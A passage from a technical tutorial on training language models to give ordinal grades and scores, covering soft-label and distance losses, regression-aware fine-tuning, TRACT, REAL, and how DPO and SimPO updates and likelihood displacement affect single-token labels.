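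Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that sampled labels did slightly better than soft targets when each image had only five or ten answers. But they trained for 200 passes and drew new labels at every pass, and results got worse when they kept the same labels for longer. Language models usually train for only a few passes, so writing one record per annotator is safer, though items with more annotators then get more weight unless one corrects for it.

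The benefit of soft labels depends on how much annotators disagree. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compared human soft labels with single labels on images. Soft labels brought the model's probabilities much closer to the human distribution on items where annotators disagreed. They made little difference on the other items, so they are of little use for a dataset with near-unanimous labels.

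Annotator disagreement shows which grades look similar, but not how much harm a wrong decision would do. For example, annotators may confuse grades 2 and 3 because the guidelines are vaguely worded, but never confuse a harmless message with a death threat. If one mistake is much more harmful than another, that information still has to come from a cost table.

### Wrong distances, blurred boundaries and weak training signals

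Wrong distances are the hardest failure to notice, because a model can fit them well and score well on a measure that uses the same distances. Training again with the distances shuffled is a way to check for this. In the reward-model experiment of Chung and colleagues, shuffling removed nearly all the gain. *Making Better Mistakes* describes the same test with random trees. Mistakes became much more severe as measured by those trees, which suggests that a network has difficulty learning relations that its inputs don't support. For some settings the share of wrong answers fell, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem with the random tree.

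Zheng and colleagues object to assumed distances more generally. They found that language models represent digits with only a weak numerical order, with 0 closer to 8 than to 1 in one model. They dropped distance from the loss and instead rewarded certainty about the correct digit. On seven mathematics benchmarks and four models, this did better than both the number token loss and DIST2Loss. The result is evidence against using distance in tasks like mathematics, where a nearly correct answer is still wrong. It is weaker evidence against using distance for ordered grades, such as a severity scale, where a near miss is a smaller error.

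Two methods avoid fixing the distances by hand. In the 2016 work on squared earth mover's distance, a version that learned them from the classifier during training performed as well as one with known distances. Threshold models learn where one grade ends and the next begins. Neither method can learn that underrating a threat is worse than overrating a joke, because that is a judgement about consequences.

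Soft targets blur the distinction between neighbouring grades, which matters when those grades lead to different decisions. Suppose a platform allows grades 0 and 1 and removes grades 2 to 4. For a message of grade 1, the soft target with β = 1 puts 29% of the probability on grades 2 to 4. A model that matches this target perfectly still picks the right grade, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. But its probabilities imply a 29% chance of removal for a message that should be allowed.

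One remedy is to sharpen the target with the blend of ten parts cross-entropy to one part soft target, which reduces the 29% to about 3%. Another is to widen the boundary by adding two steps to every distance that crosses it, which reduces the 29% to 5% and keeps the grades on each side close together. Checking calibration separately for the decision to remove, using messages just below and just above the boundary, can reveal the problem.

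The third failure, poor training with a distance loss alone, has better support from the mathematics than from experiments. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, tested it in the competition on annotator disagreement that Leonardelli and colleagues organised. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller language model, to predict the distribution of ratings. One of their losses was the absolute difference between cumulative distributions, which is the earth mover's distance the competition used for scoring. Another replaced the absolute difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a different measure of how far apart two distributions are.

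On sarcasm ratings from 1 to 6, the first loss gave a distance of 0.800 and the second 0.831. The team's best result from prompting GPT-4o with examples was 0.792, so training with the distance alone was competitive. On paraphrase ratings from −5 to 5, the same training did worse, at 1.590 against 1.12 for prompting with examples and explanations. That dataset had only 400 training items and four annotators for eleven possible ratings. These limits, rather than a flaw in the loss, could explain the weak result.

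Ignatev and colleagues suspected that the loss was spreading probability across neighbouring ratings. The formula allows this. If the true grade is 3, a model that puts 0.8 on grade 3 and 0.2 on grade 1 has an expected distance of 0.40, and so does a model that puts 0.6 on grade 3 and 0.4 on grade 2. Cross-entropy gives the two models different losses, 0.22 and 0.51. To counter the suspected spreading, the team averaged the predictions with those of a model trained on mean absolute error, but the scores changed by no more than the variation between runs.

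When smearing occurs, the probability of the correct grade is low even though the distance score looks good, so both are worth tracking during training. If that probability stays low, or if the model's confident mistakes don't improve, adding cross-entropy restores a strong push towards the correct grade. DIST2Loss, the number token loss and the combined ordinal loss of Kasa and colleagues all include cross-entropy.

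## Training a model to give numerical scores

A language model that grades another model's answers, for example from 1 to 5, is called a judge. Its score can be fractional, because software can compute it from the probabilities the judge assigns to each grade. The best way to compute the score depends on how errors are penalised.

### Mode, median and mean

Software normally takes the most probable grade, the mode. This is the best choice if only exactly right answers count, since answering grade $v$ is wrong with probability $1-p_v$.

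The median minimises the expected absolute error. Raising an answer by one grade brings it closer to every higher grade and further from all the others, so it reduces the expected error only while more than half of the probability lies above the answer. For squared error, the expected error of answering $v$ is $\sum_k p_k (k-v)^2$, where $p_k$ is the probability of grade $k$. Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives the mean, $v=\sum_k k\,p_k$.

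| Measure | Best answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | mode | 3 | 3 |
| Mean absolute error | median | 3 | 3 |
| Mean squared error | mean | 2.63 | 1.74 |

Model B's mean is low because it puts 35% on grade 0. Moving only three percentage points from grade 3 to grade 0 would lower its median to 2 but leave its mode at 3. For the example message, whose true grade is 3, the mode is right and the mean is off by 1.26. But if model B's probabilities match how often each grade is correct, then over many messages with these probabilities, answering 3 would give a mean squared error of 3.60, while answering with the mean, 1.74, would give 2.01.

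Unequal penalties require different rules for choosing the grade. If grading too low is penalised twice as heavily as grading too high, the best answer is the lowest grade with at least two thirds of the probability at or below it. That is grade 3 for both models.

*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) used existing PaLM-2 models of three sizes without training them. It drew 16 answers per question and took their median or mean. On Amazon star ratings, the median reduced mean absolute error from 0.495 to 0.474 with the smallest model, but only from 0.294 to 0.291 with the largest.

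The mean was more useful for ranking. On sentence pairs rated for similarity, a measure of how well the scores ordered the pairs rose from 0.905 to 0.961 with the largest model, probably because averages can separate pairs that would otherwise tie. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the true mean also gives the highest possible Pearson correlation, the usual measure for judges.

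### Regression-aware fine-tuning

The accuracy of an average grade depends on the probabilities used to compute it. Plain cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gives the correct grade, not on how it divides the rest among the wrong grades, although this changes the average.

Regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), which Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, trains the model on the error of the average itself. At the position where the score belongs, the software reads the probabilities of the digit tokens, multiplies each by its digit and adds up the results. The loss is the squared difference between this expected score and the true score $y$:

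$$\Big(\sum_k k\,p_k - y\Big)^2$$

For the example message it is 0.14 for model A and 1.59 for model B. Training needs no sampled answers, because a single pass through the model gives all the digit probabilities.

The expected squared cost, which was 0.75 for model A and 3.60 for model B, is the RAFT loss plus the variance of the model's distribution (0.61 and 2.01). RAFT leaves out the variance, so it doesn't penalise a model for being uncertain. Lukasik and colleagues prove that a model minimises the expected squared cost by putting all its probability on one grade, so it can't express a score between two grades. In a separate comparison on sentence similarity, training with the expected squared cost gave a root mean squared error of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for RAFT.

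The disadvantage of RAFT is that it constrains only the expected score, $\hat y$. A model that puts 25% on grade 0 and 75% on grade 4 has no loss on a grade 3 message. The gradient has the same problem. The derivative with respect to grade $k$'s logit is $2(\hat y-y)\,p_k\,(k-\hat y)$. In model B, one training step raises grade 4 with a strength of 0.11 and grade 2 with a strength of 0.02, although both are one grade from the truth, because the probability on grade 4 offsets the probability on grade 0.

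An experiment by Lukasik and colleagues suggests that, in practice, the probability of a digit after training with RAFT alone need not be the probability of that grade. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on reviews of wireless products with the digits reversed, so that the token "1" counted as 5 and "5" as 1. The error rose only from 0.47 to 0.48. Using only the probability of "5", multiplied by five, also gave an error of 0.48.

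The table below gives root mean squared errors for Gemma-2 models. The regression head is a small added layer that outputs a number directly.

| Task and model size | SFT, decoded score | SFT, mean score | Regression head | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless product reviews, 2B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Wireless product reviews, 9B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Music reviews, 2B | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
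| Sentence similarity, 9B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

RAFT was far better than SFT on the reviews but only slightly better than the regression head. Averaging after ordinary SFT usually helped but made one of these results worse. The measure favours methods that output averages, and these figures don't show how often a rounded score would be exactly right. A small model may be enough for some tasks. On sentence similarity, RoBERTa Large, with 356 million parameters, had an error of 0.59, while a 2-billion-parameter model trained with RAFT had an error of 0.54.

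Lukasik and colleagues attribute RAFT's advantage over the head to pretraining, since a pretrained model's digit probabilities give a reasonable score before any fine-tuning. When they started from random weights, the head did better.

The original RAFT loss is the squared error alone. Later methods add a next-token term, the cross-entropy on the correct score. For the example message, this term adds 0.69 to both models' losses. It also removes the loophole described above, because a model that puts no probability on grade 3 would now have an infinite loss.

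### TRACT: writing reasoning before the score

Judges often explain their assessment before giving a score. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, combined RAFT with such written reasoning. The model writes an explanation that ends with a fixed phrase, "So the overall score is", and the software computes the expected score from the digit probabilities that follow. With $s$ for the explanation and $x$ for the input, the loss is

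$$\lambda\Big(\sum_k k\,p(k\mid x,s)-y\Big)^2-\log p(s,y\mid x)$$

The second term, ordinary cross-entropy on the explanation and the correct score, matters for the text as well as the score. When Chiang and colleagues trained with cross-entropy first and then with squared error alone, the model often failed to finish its explanations properly or to write the phrase that marks where the score begins.

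Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from explanations and scores written by GPT-4. It then writes its own explanation and score for every training example, and the software replaces the model's score with the original one. In the second stage, a copy of the model from before the first stage learns from these new examples.

The second stage exists because a judge in use has to rely on its own explanations. After the first stage, the model's root mean squared error on the training data was 0.12 with GPT-4's explanations but 0.63 with its own. After the second stage, it was 0.45 with either the explanations used in training or newly written ones. GPT-4's explanations probably revealed the score. The model's own explanations are sometimes wrong, so training on them with the correct scores can teach it how much to rely on them.

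Chiang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on Feedback Collection, a set of about 100,000 graded answers that GPT-4 generated. They tested the judges on Feedback Bench, which comes from the same source, and on FLASK, Vicuna Bench and MT Bench. The table gives Mistral's Pearson correlation with the reference scores, averaged over the four tests.

| Training | Score used | Correlation |
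|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no reasoning | decoded | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy, GPT-4's reasoning | decoded | 0.557 |
| RAFT, no reasoning | mean | 0.623 |
| TRACT | mean | 0.650 |
| TRACT without the second stage | mean | 0.556 |
| TRACT, second stage continued from the first-stage model | mean | 0.515 |
| Cross-entropy, the model's own reasoning | mean | 0.617 |
| Cross-entropy, the model's own reasoning | decoded | 0.521 |

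Without the second stage, the squared error was no better than cross-entropy on the same explanations. Continuing from the first-stage model was even worse, perhaps because that model had memorised GPT-4's explanations.

The last two rows show the effects of the loss and the scoring rule separately. With the model's own reasoning and cross-entropy, switching from the decoded score to the mean raised the correlation from 0.521 to 0.617. Adding squared error to the training raised it further to 0.650. The change of scoring rule, which needs no training, accounts for about three quarters of the total gain. Part of that may come from removing random noise, since the judges sampled their decoded scores at a temperature of 1 instead of taking the most probable one.

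Reasoning added little to RAFT, raising the correlation from 0.623 to 0.650 with Mistral and from 0.642 to 0.675 with Llama. Llama trained with cross-entropy and reasoning reached 0.574. TRACT's two stages took about 100 hours on one GPU, and the judge has to write an explanation every time it is used. For a task as simple as grading a message, RAFT without reasoning is a sensible first choice.

The scores behind these averages also differ greatly between tests. TRACT with Mistral reached 0.931 on Feedback Bench but between 0.518 and 0.593 on the other three. Learning to agree with GPT-4 on familiar kinds of data is much easier than learning to grade well on other kinds.

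### REAL: rewarding reasoning that leads to better scores

TRACT's second stage trains on every explanation the model wrote, good or bad. Reinforcement learning can favour the better ones. The model writes several explanations for the same input, and training makes those with a higher reward more likely.

The usual reward is 1 for an exactly correct score and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model writes two explanations for the message about the bus. After the first, it assigns the same probabilities to the grades as model A, and after the second, the same probabilities as model B. If it answers 3, the correct score, both times, both explanations get a reward of 1. A reward based on the distance between the written score and the correct one would also be the same for both explanations, because both distances are zero.

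REAL computes the reward from the probabilities instead:

$$r=-(\hat y-y)^2+\lambda\log p_y$$

With λ = 1, the rewards are −0.83 and −2.28. Training compares each explanation's reward with the average of the others, so it makes the explanation that led to model A's probabilities more likely.

Because the reward depends on the model's own probabilities, the gradient has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\,r\,\nabla\log p(s\mid x)+\nabla r\,\big]$$

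The $\nabla\log p(s\mid x)$ term changes which explanations the model writes. The $\nabla r$ term, like TRACT's training, improves the score that follows a given explanation.

Zhang and colleagues used the same training data and tests as Chiang and colleagues. All the correlations below use the mean score.

| Model | RAFT with reasoning | TRACT | Exact-match reward | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
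| Qwen3-8B | 0.619 | 0.631 | 0.632 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.626 | not trained | not trained | 0.710 |

The gain over TRACT was about 0.04 to 0.05. The larger gain at 32 billion parameters is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing power to train TRACT at that size. Their RAFT baseline also learned from written reasoning, and its result with Mistral matches that of TRACT without the second stage. This baseline is therefore weaker than the original RAFT without reasoning, which Chiang and colleagues measured at 0.623.

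With Mistral, REAL improved on TRACT in mean absolute error (0.697 against 0.813) as well as in correlation. The improvement came on unfamiliar data such as MT Bench, where correlation rose from 0.521 to 0.593. On the more familiar Feedback Bench, it fell slightly, from 0.939 to 0.932.

Distance explains only part of this benefit, and much of it comes from judging explanations by the model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also tested JEPO, which rewards an explanation for making the correct score more probable and ignores how far off the other scores are. With Mistral, JEPO reached 0.663, while REAL reached 0.660 with only the squared-error part of its reward and 0.679 with both parts.

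A distance reward on the written score reached only 0.634, hardly more than TRACT. *From Pixels to Feelings* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results with a similar reward for training a model to score images. Compared with SFT on distance-based soft targets, the reward reduced mean squared error from 3.84 to 1.76 for beauty and from 5.78 to 4.51 for emotion, but increased it from 7.02 to 7.92 for funniness and from 15.5 to 16.6 for memorability. It also lowered performance on unrelated tasks by 3.4%, while SFT left it almost unchanged.

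REAL also needs more computation. After the initial supervised training, training a 7-billion-parameter model took another 100 GPU-hours on more powerful hardware than TRACT used. With four explanations per input instead of 16, the correlation was only 0.637.

### The missing comparison with preference optimisation

Neither TRACT nor REAL includes a judge trained with DPO or SimPO as a baseline. The closest baseline is Prometheus-2-7B, which merges the weights of a model trained to give scores with those of a model trained to choose the better of two answers. It started from the same Mistral model as TRACT and was also trained on ranking data.

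In the experiments of Chiang and colleagues, Prometheus had an average correlation of 0.591 using decoded scores and 0.607 using mean scores, compared with 0.623 for RAFT and 0.650 for TRACT. This shows that extra pairwise data did not make up for a loss that ignores how far a predicted score is from the correct one. It is little evidence about DPO, which uses such pairs differently. Prometheus also improved when it averaged scores from several explanations, so its disadvantage was largest with only one explanation.

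Preference pairs can also supply numerical targets. Zhang and colleagues took pairs in which both answers had scores from 1 to 5, subtracted one score from the other and added 5. The resulting target, from 1 to 9, shows how much better one answer is, which a plain preference pair does not. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with REAL on these targets chose the better answer in 76.9%, 76.3% and 79.7% of cases on three other tests, compared with 75.6%, 75.6% and 79.2% for TRACT.

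### Long numbers, unequal steps and split opinions

Reading digit probabilities is simple only when each score is one token. If the tokeniser splits numbers into digits, 1 and 10 both start with the token "1", so on a scale from 0 to 10 the software has to compute the probability of every complete score, which takes more work. *RELISH* (2026) explains that the alternatives are to sample several answers or evaluate a grid of possible values.

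Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling long scales to the range from 0 to 9. A score of 73 out of 100 becomes 6.57, which a model can express by assigning 43% probability to the digit 6 and 57% to 7. The squared error works with this target, but there is no single correct digit for the next-token term. Lukasik and colleagues instead added new tokens for values such as 0.05 and 0.10, and found no significant difference between finer and coarser scales.

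*SPR-RAFT* adapts regression-aware training to biomedical quantities, where 5.10 is close to 5.11 but far from 510. Ordinary cross-entropy may also be enough for long numbers. *Decoding-Based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) found that models trained with cross-entropy to write numbers token by token performed as well as standard regression heads and could represent whole distributions.

The mean also assumes equal steps between grades. If harm doubled with each grade from 1 onwards, the formula could use the values 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the expected harm would be 3.53 for model A and 2.32 for model B. Someone has to choose these values. Lukasik and colleagues let the model learn them for star ratings, which brought no improvement, but they still measured errors in equally spaced stars. The median needs only the order of the grades, so it is safer when nobody can justify the distances between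 them.

An average can also hide a split between two plausible grades. Model B's mean of 1.74, for example, rounds to grade 2, which is unlikely under its own probabilities. A model with 26% on grade 1 and 74% on grade 2 has the same mean, but its probability is split between neighbouring grades, while model B's is split mainly between the grades for a harmless message and a severe threat. A moderation team might accept the first model's score and send model B's message to a person. Reporting the variance with the mean would distinguish the first model (0.19) from model B (2.01), as long as the digit probabilities still represent grades. RAFT alone does not ensure that, which is another reason to keep the next-token term.

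When a model writes out its reasoning before giving a score, a single explanation can hide the split. If half of the model's explanations treat the bus message as a threat and half as friendly advice, each may still end in a confident score, either 3 or 0. Sampling several explanations would show the disagreement. Averaging ten explanations raised REAL's correlation only from 0.679 to 0.681, so the main reason to sample more than one is to find the messages on which they disagree.

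## What DPO and SimPO change in a model

Most of the supervised losses above raise or lower the probability of every grade at each step. DPO and SimPO compare two outputs at a time, and the probabilities of all other outputs change only as a side effect.

### Deriving DPO from a reward

DPO starts from the Bradley–Terry model of choices. The model gives each output $y$ for an input $x$ a score, the reward $r(x,y)$. The probability that people prefer one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

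$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Equal rewards give an even split, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Before DPO, developers usually fitted a reward model to people's choices and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model $\pi$ to earn a high reward. A penalty kept it close to the reference model:

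$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own outputs. It is zero when the two models agree, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with a single loss.

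The first step is to find the best possible model. Let $Z(x)$ be the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all outputs, and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training cannot change the first term, and the second is best when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Suppose the true grade is 3, the reward is minus the distance from that grade, and β is 1. If the reference model gives all five grades equal probability, $\pi^*$ is the soft target described earlier, (0.026, 0.070, 0.192, 0.521, 0.192). If model B is the reference, $\pi^*$ is (0.032, 0.025, 0.020, 0.910, 0.013). Grade 0 is still more likely than grade 2, despite its lower reward, because model B gave grade 0 much more probability to begin with.

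The second step is to solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it exactly. But it is the same for both outputs in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training, and taking minus the log-probability of the observed preference, gives the DPO loss for a chosen output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$:

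$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l\big)$$

Here $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward, and $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are its values for the chosen and the rejected output.

In DPO's derivation, the size of a reward difference comes from how often people disagree. Pairs made from labels usually contain no disagreement, because the annotated grade is always the chosen output. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a share α of people preferred the chosen output, perfect training would multiply the reference model's odds of that output over the rejected one by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. With β = 0.1, that factor is 58 when 60% agree and about 3.5 billion when 90% agree. When everyone agrees there is no finite optimum, so the final odds depend on when training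 stops, not on how wrong the rejected grade is.

The reference model is normally the SFT model. When there isn't one, Rafailov and colleagues make the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen outputs. DPO on labels therefore usually follows SFT, so a fair comparison needs to include the SFT model it started from.

### The SimPO loss and both gradients

A language model generates text from its own probabilities, without consulting a reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argued that the training score should match this. They score an output by its average log-probability per token and require the chosen output to win by a target margin γ:

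$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. They tried β values from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, two tests of chat quality. It also cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%.

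These results provide little evidence about grading. In one setup, removing the division by length lowered the AlpacaEval score from 21.5% to 11.9%, while removing the margin lowered it to 16.8%. If every label is one token, the division by length has no effect.

The gradients have the same form:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big]$$

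$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(s_l-s_w+\gamma)\,\Big[\tfrac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\tfrac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\Big]$$

In the second formula, $s$ is β times the average log-probability. The bracket gives the direction of the update, towards the chosen output and away from the rejected one, and the factor in front gives the update's weight.

### One update on a single-token grade

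For single-token labels, the difference between two log-probabilities is just the difference between two logits, because the softmax denominator cancels. The losses become

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(z_w-z_l)-\beta(z_w^{\mathrm{ref}}-z_l^{\mathrm{ref}})\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(z_w-z_l)-\gamma\big)$$

DPO and SimPO usually use different values of β, and they subtract different amounts from the gap between the model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. SimPO subtracts the same margin for every pair, while DPO subtracts the reference model's gap for that pair.

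Suppose a model gives each of five grades, 0 to 4, a probability of 0.2 and trains on the pair "3 over 0". DPO and SimPO both raise the logit of 3, lower the logit of 0 by the same amount and leave the other logits unchanged. If the two logits each move by one unit, the probabilities become (0.060, 0.164, 0.164, 0.447, 0.164). Grades 1, 2 and 4 are still tied, so the model has learned nothing about which of them is closest to 3. The pair "3 over 2" would have produced the same probabilities with grades 0 and 2 exchanged, making grade 2 the least likely even though it is only one grade away from 3.

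The weight of the update doesn't supply the missing information. At the start of DPO training, the model is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of β/2. SimPO's weight depends on the model's current probabilities. The table uses β = 0.1 for DPO, and β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO. Values are comparable only within a column, because the learning rate also affects the step size.

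| Model and pair | DPO, first step | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities, 3 over 0 | 0.05 | 1.46 |
| Model A, 3 over 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Model A, 3 over 2 | 0.05 | 1.14 |
| Model B, 3 over 0 | 0.05 | 1.14 |
| Model B, 3 over 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

SimPO most strongly corrects whichever wrong grade currently has the highest probability, which is the near miss in model A and the serious mistake in model B. Plain cross-entropy does the same. Neither DPO nor SimPO accounts for the distance between labels unless the training pairs or an added offset encode it.

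The same grade can also be preferred in one pair and rejected in another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in an idealised setting, a DPO step raises an output's probability if it wins its pairs more often than the current model implies. At the first step, the model implies an even chance for every pair, so if grade 2 beats 0 in one pair and loses to 3 in another, the two updates to its logit cancel. An output that appears in no pair gets no training signal of its own.

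Labels of unequal length create a problem specific to SimPO. In the Llama models described earlier, SUPPORTS has three tokens and REFUTES has two. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, it will answer REFUTES. But their average log-probabilities per token are −0.27 and −0.30, so SimPO scores SUPPORTS higher. The target margin makes this less likely to matter, but single-token labels avoid the problem.

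### A lower loss can leave the wrong answer on top

DPO's loss starts at log 2, or 0.693, for every pair, whether or not the reference model has the pair in the right order. Suppose the reference model gives the true label a probability of 0.1 and a wrong label 0.6. The wrong label is six times as likely, so the model must multiply the odds by six before the order changes. With β = 0.1, it reaches that point when the loss is

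$$-\log\sigma(0.1\times\log 6)\approx 0.61$$

At a loss of 0.65, training appears to be working, but the wrong label is still about 2.5 times as likely as the true one. If the reference model had given the true label a probability of 0.001 and the wrong one 0.996, the loss would have to fall to 0.41 before the two were equally likely. Chen and colleagues prove the general rule that the model ranks the two outputs correctly only when the loss is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, where $c$ is the log of the reference model's odds in favour of the rejected output.

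DPO does keep pushing on such a pair. In the first example, its weight falls only from 0.050 at the start to 0.046 when the order changes. But DPO doesn't push harder on pairs the reference model has in the wrong order. SimPO does, with a weight of 1.98 when the true label has probability 0.1 and the wrong one 0.6, and 0.14 when the probabilities are swapped. For single-token labels and γ = 1, the order is also right exactly when SimPO's loss is below 1.31, whatever model training started from.

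Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy are easy to confuse. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen output has the higher probability. Reward accuracy, which training logs often show for DPO, is the share in which the chosen output has the higher implicit reward, which depends on how much its probability has changed from the reference model. If training moves the true label from 0.10 to 0.15 and the wrong one from 0.60 to 0.50, the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy, but the model still gives the wrong answer. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also defines accuracy by the change from the reference model, so its results don't directly show which answer the model would give.

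In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that existing preference-trained models had low ranking accuracy. On pairs from AlpacaFarm, a set of chat responses, four models of about 7 billion parameters ranked 53% to 54% correctly by average log-probability and 40% to 42% by total log-probability. With perfect training on the same preferences, the median accuracies would have been 73% to 98% by average and 93% to 99% by total. The researchers also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO. When its validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model initially ranked wrongly.

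Similarly, Meng and colleagues found that almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model ordered correctly by implicit reward were in the wrong order by average log-probability.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. They come from long responses of different lengths, where a good answer can have a low total probability just because it is long. The theorem still holds for labels, where the issue matters more because a classifier is right only when it ranks the true label above every other label.

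*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 2 7B on lists of four driving responses, ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. It used a ranking loss based on average log-probabilities, with no reference model. On 600 unseen lists, the trained model put the best response first 99.5% of the time, but it could no longer write normal text, for reasons explained below.

### Likelihood displacement

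DPO can train a model to rank a pair correctly while making the chosen output less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen output a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Changing these to 0.8 and 0.05 reduces DPO's loss to 0.63 at β = 0.1. Changing them to 0.2 and 0.001 instead reduces the loss further, to 0.52, although almost 80% of the probability is then on outputs outside the pair. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that driving the rejected output's probability to zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the chosen output.

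This fall in the chosen output's probability is called likelihood displacement. Mouiche and Bahi (2026, *Gradient-Gated DPO*) observed it when they trained Pythia-410M on a standard set of chat preferences. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected ones by 26.35, so the margin grew by 14.45. The log-probability of the outputs that were already most likely under the model rose by 5.85.

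Displacement can occur with single-token labels only because the logits are connected. If each logit could move independently, raising the chosen logit and lowering another would always make the chosen label more likely. But a network computes every logit from the same vector $h$, the hidden state that summarises the input. Each token's logit is the dot product of $h$ with that token's unembedding vector $W_k$. A DPO step on a pair that prefers label 3 to label 2 moves $h$ in the direction $W_3-W_2$, which changes the logit of every token whose unembedding vector has a component in that direction.

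As a simplified example of how this could go wrong with grades, suppose the unembeddings of the digits 0 to 4 lie at equal intervals along a line. The direction from 2 to 3 is then also the direction from 3 to 4, so training on "3 over 2" favours grade 4 even more than grade 3. If this training widens model A's logit gap between 3 and 2 by two units, its probabilities become about (0.00, 0.00, 0.04, 0.39, 0.57). Grade 3 has fallen from 0.50 to 0.39, and the model now answers 4. Real digits probably don't line up this neatly, since Zheng and colleagues found only a weak numerical order in their representations.

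Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, observed such shifts in real models. They first used SFT to teach models to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. They then trained each model with DPO on a single statement, repeating this ten times with different statements. The table gives the chosen word's average probability before training and at its lowest point.

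| Model | Chosen over rejected | Before | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Some of the probability went to harmless variants, such as lowercase "yes". But when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings, words with the opposite meaning often gained probability. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. If a grader's probability moved from "3" to "3" with a space before it, software could add the two probabilities together, but a move from "3" to "4" would change the grade.

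According to the theory in the same paper, displacement in the single-token case is stronger when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. It is also stronger when other likely tokens have unembeddings that point in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected unembeddings.

For longer outputs, the hidden states matter too. Razin and colleagues measure their similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H^+$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the chosen output's tokens, and $H^-$ the corresponding sum for the rejected output, then

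$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

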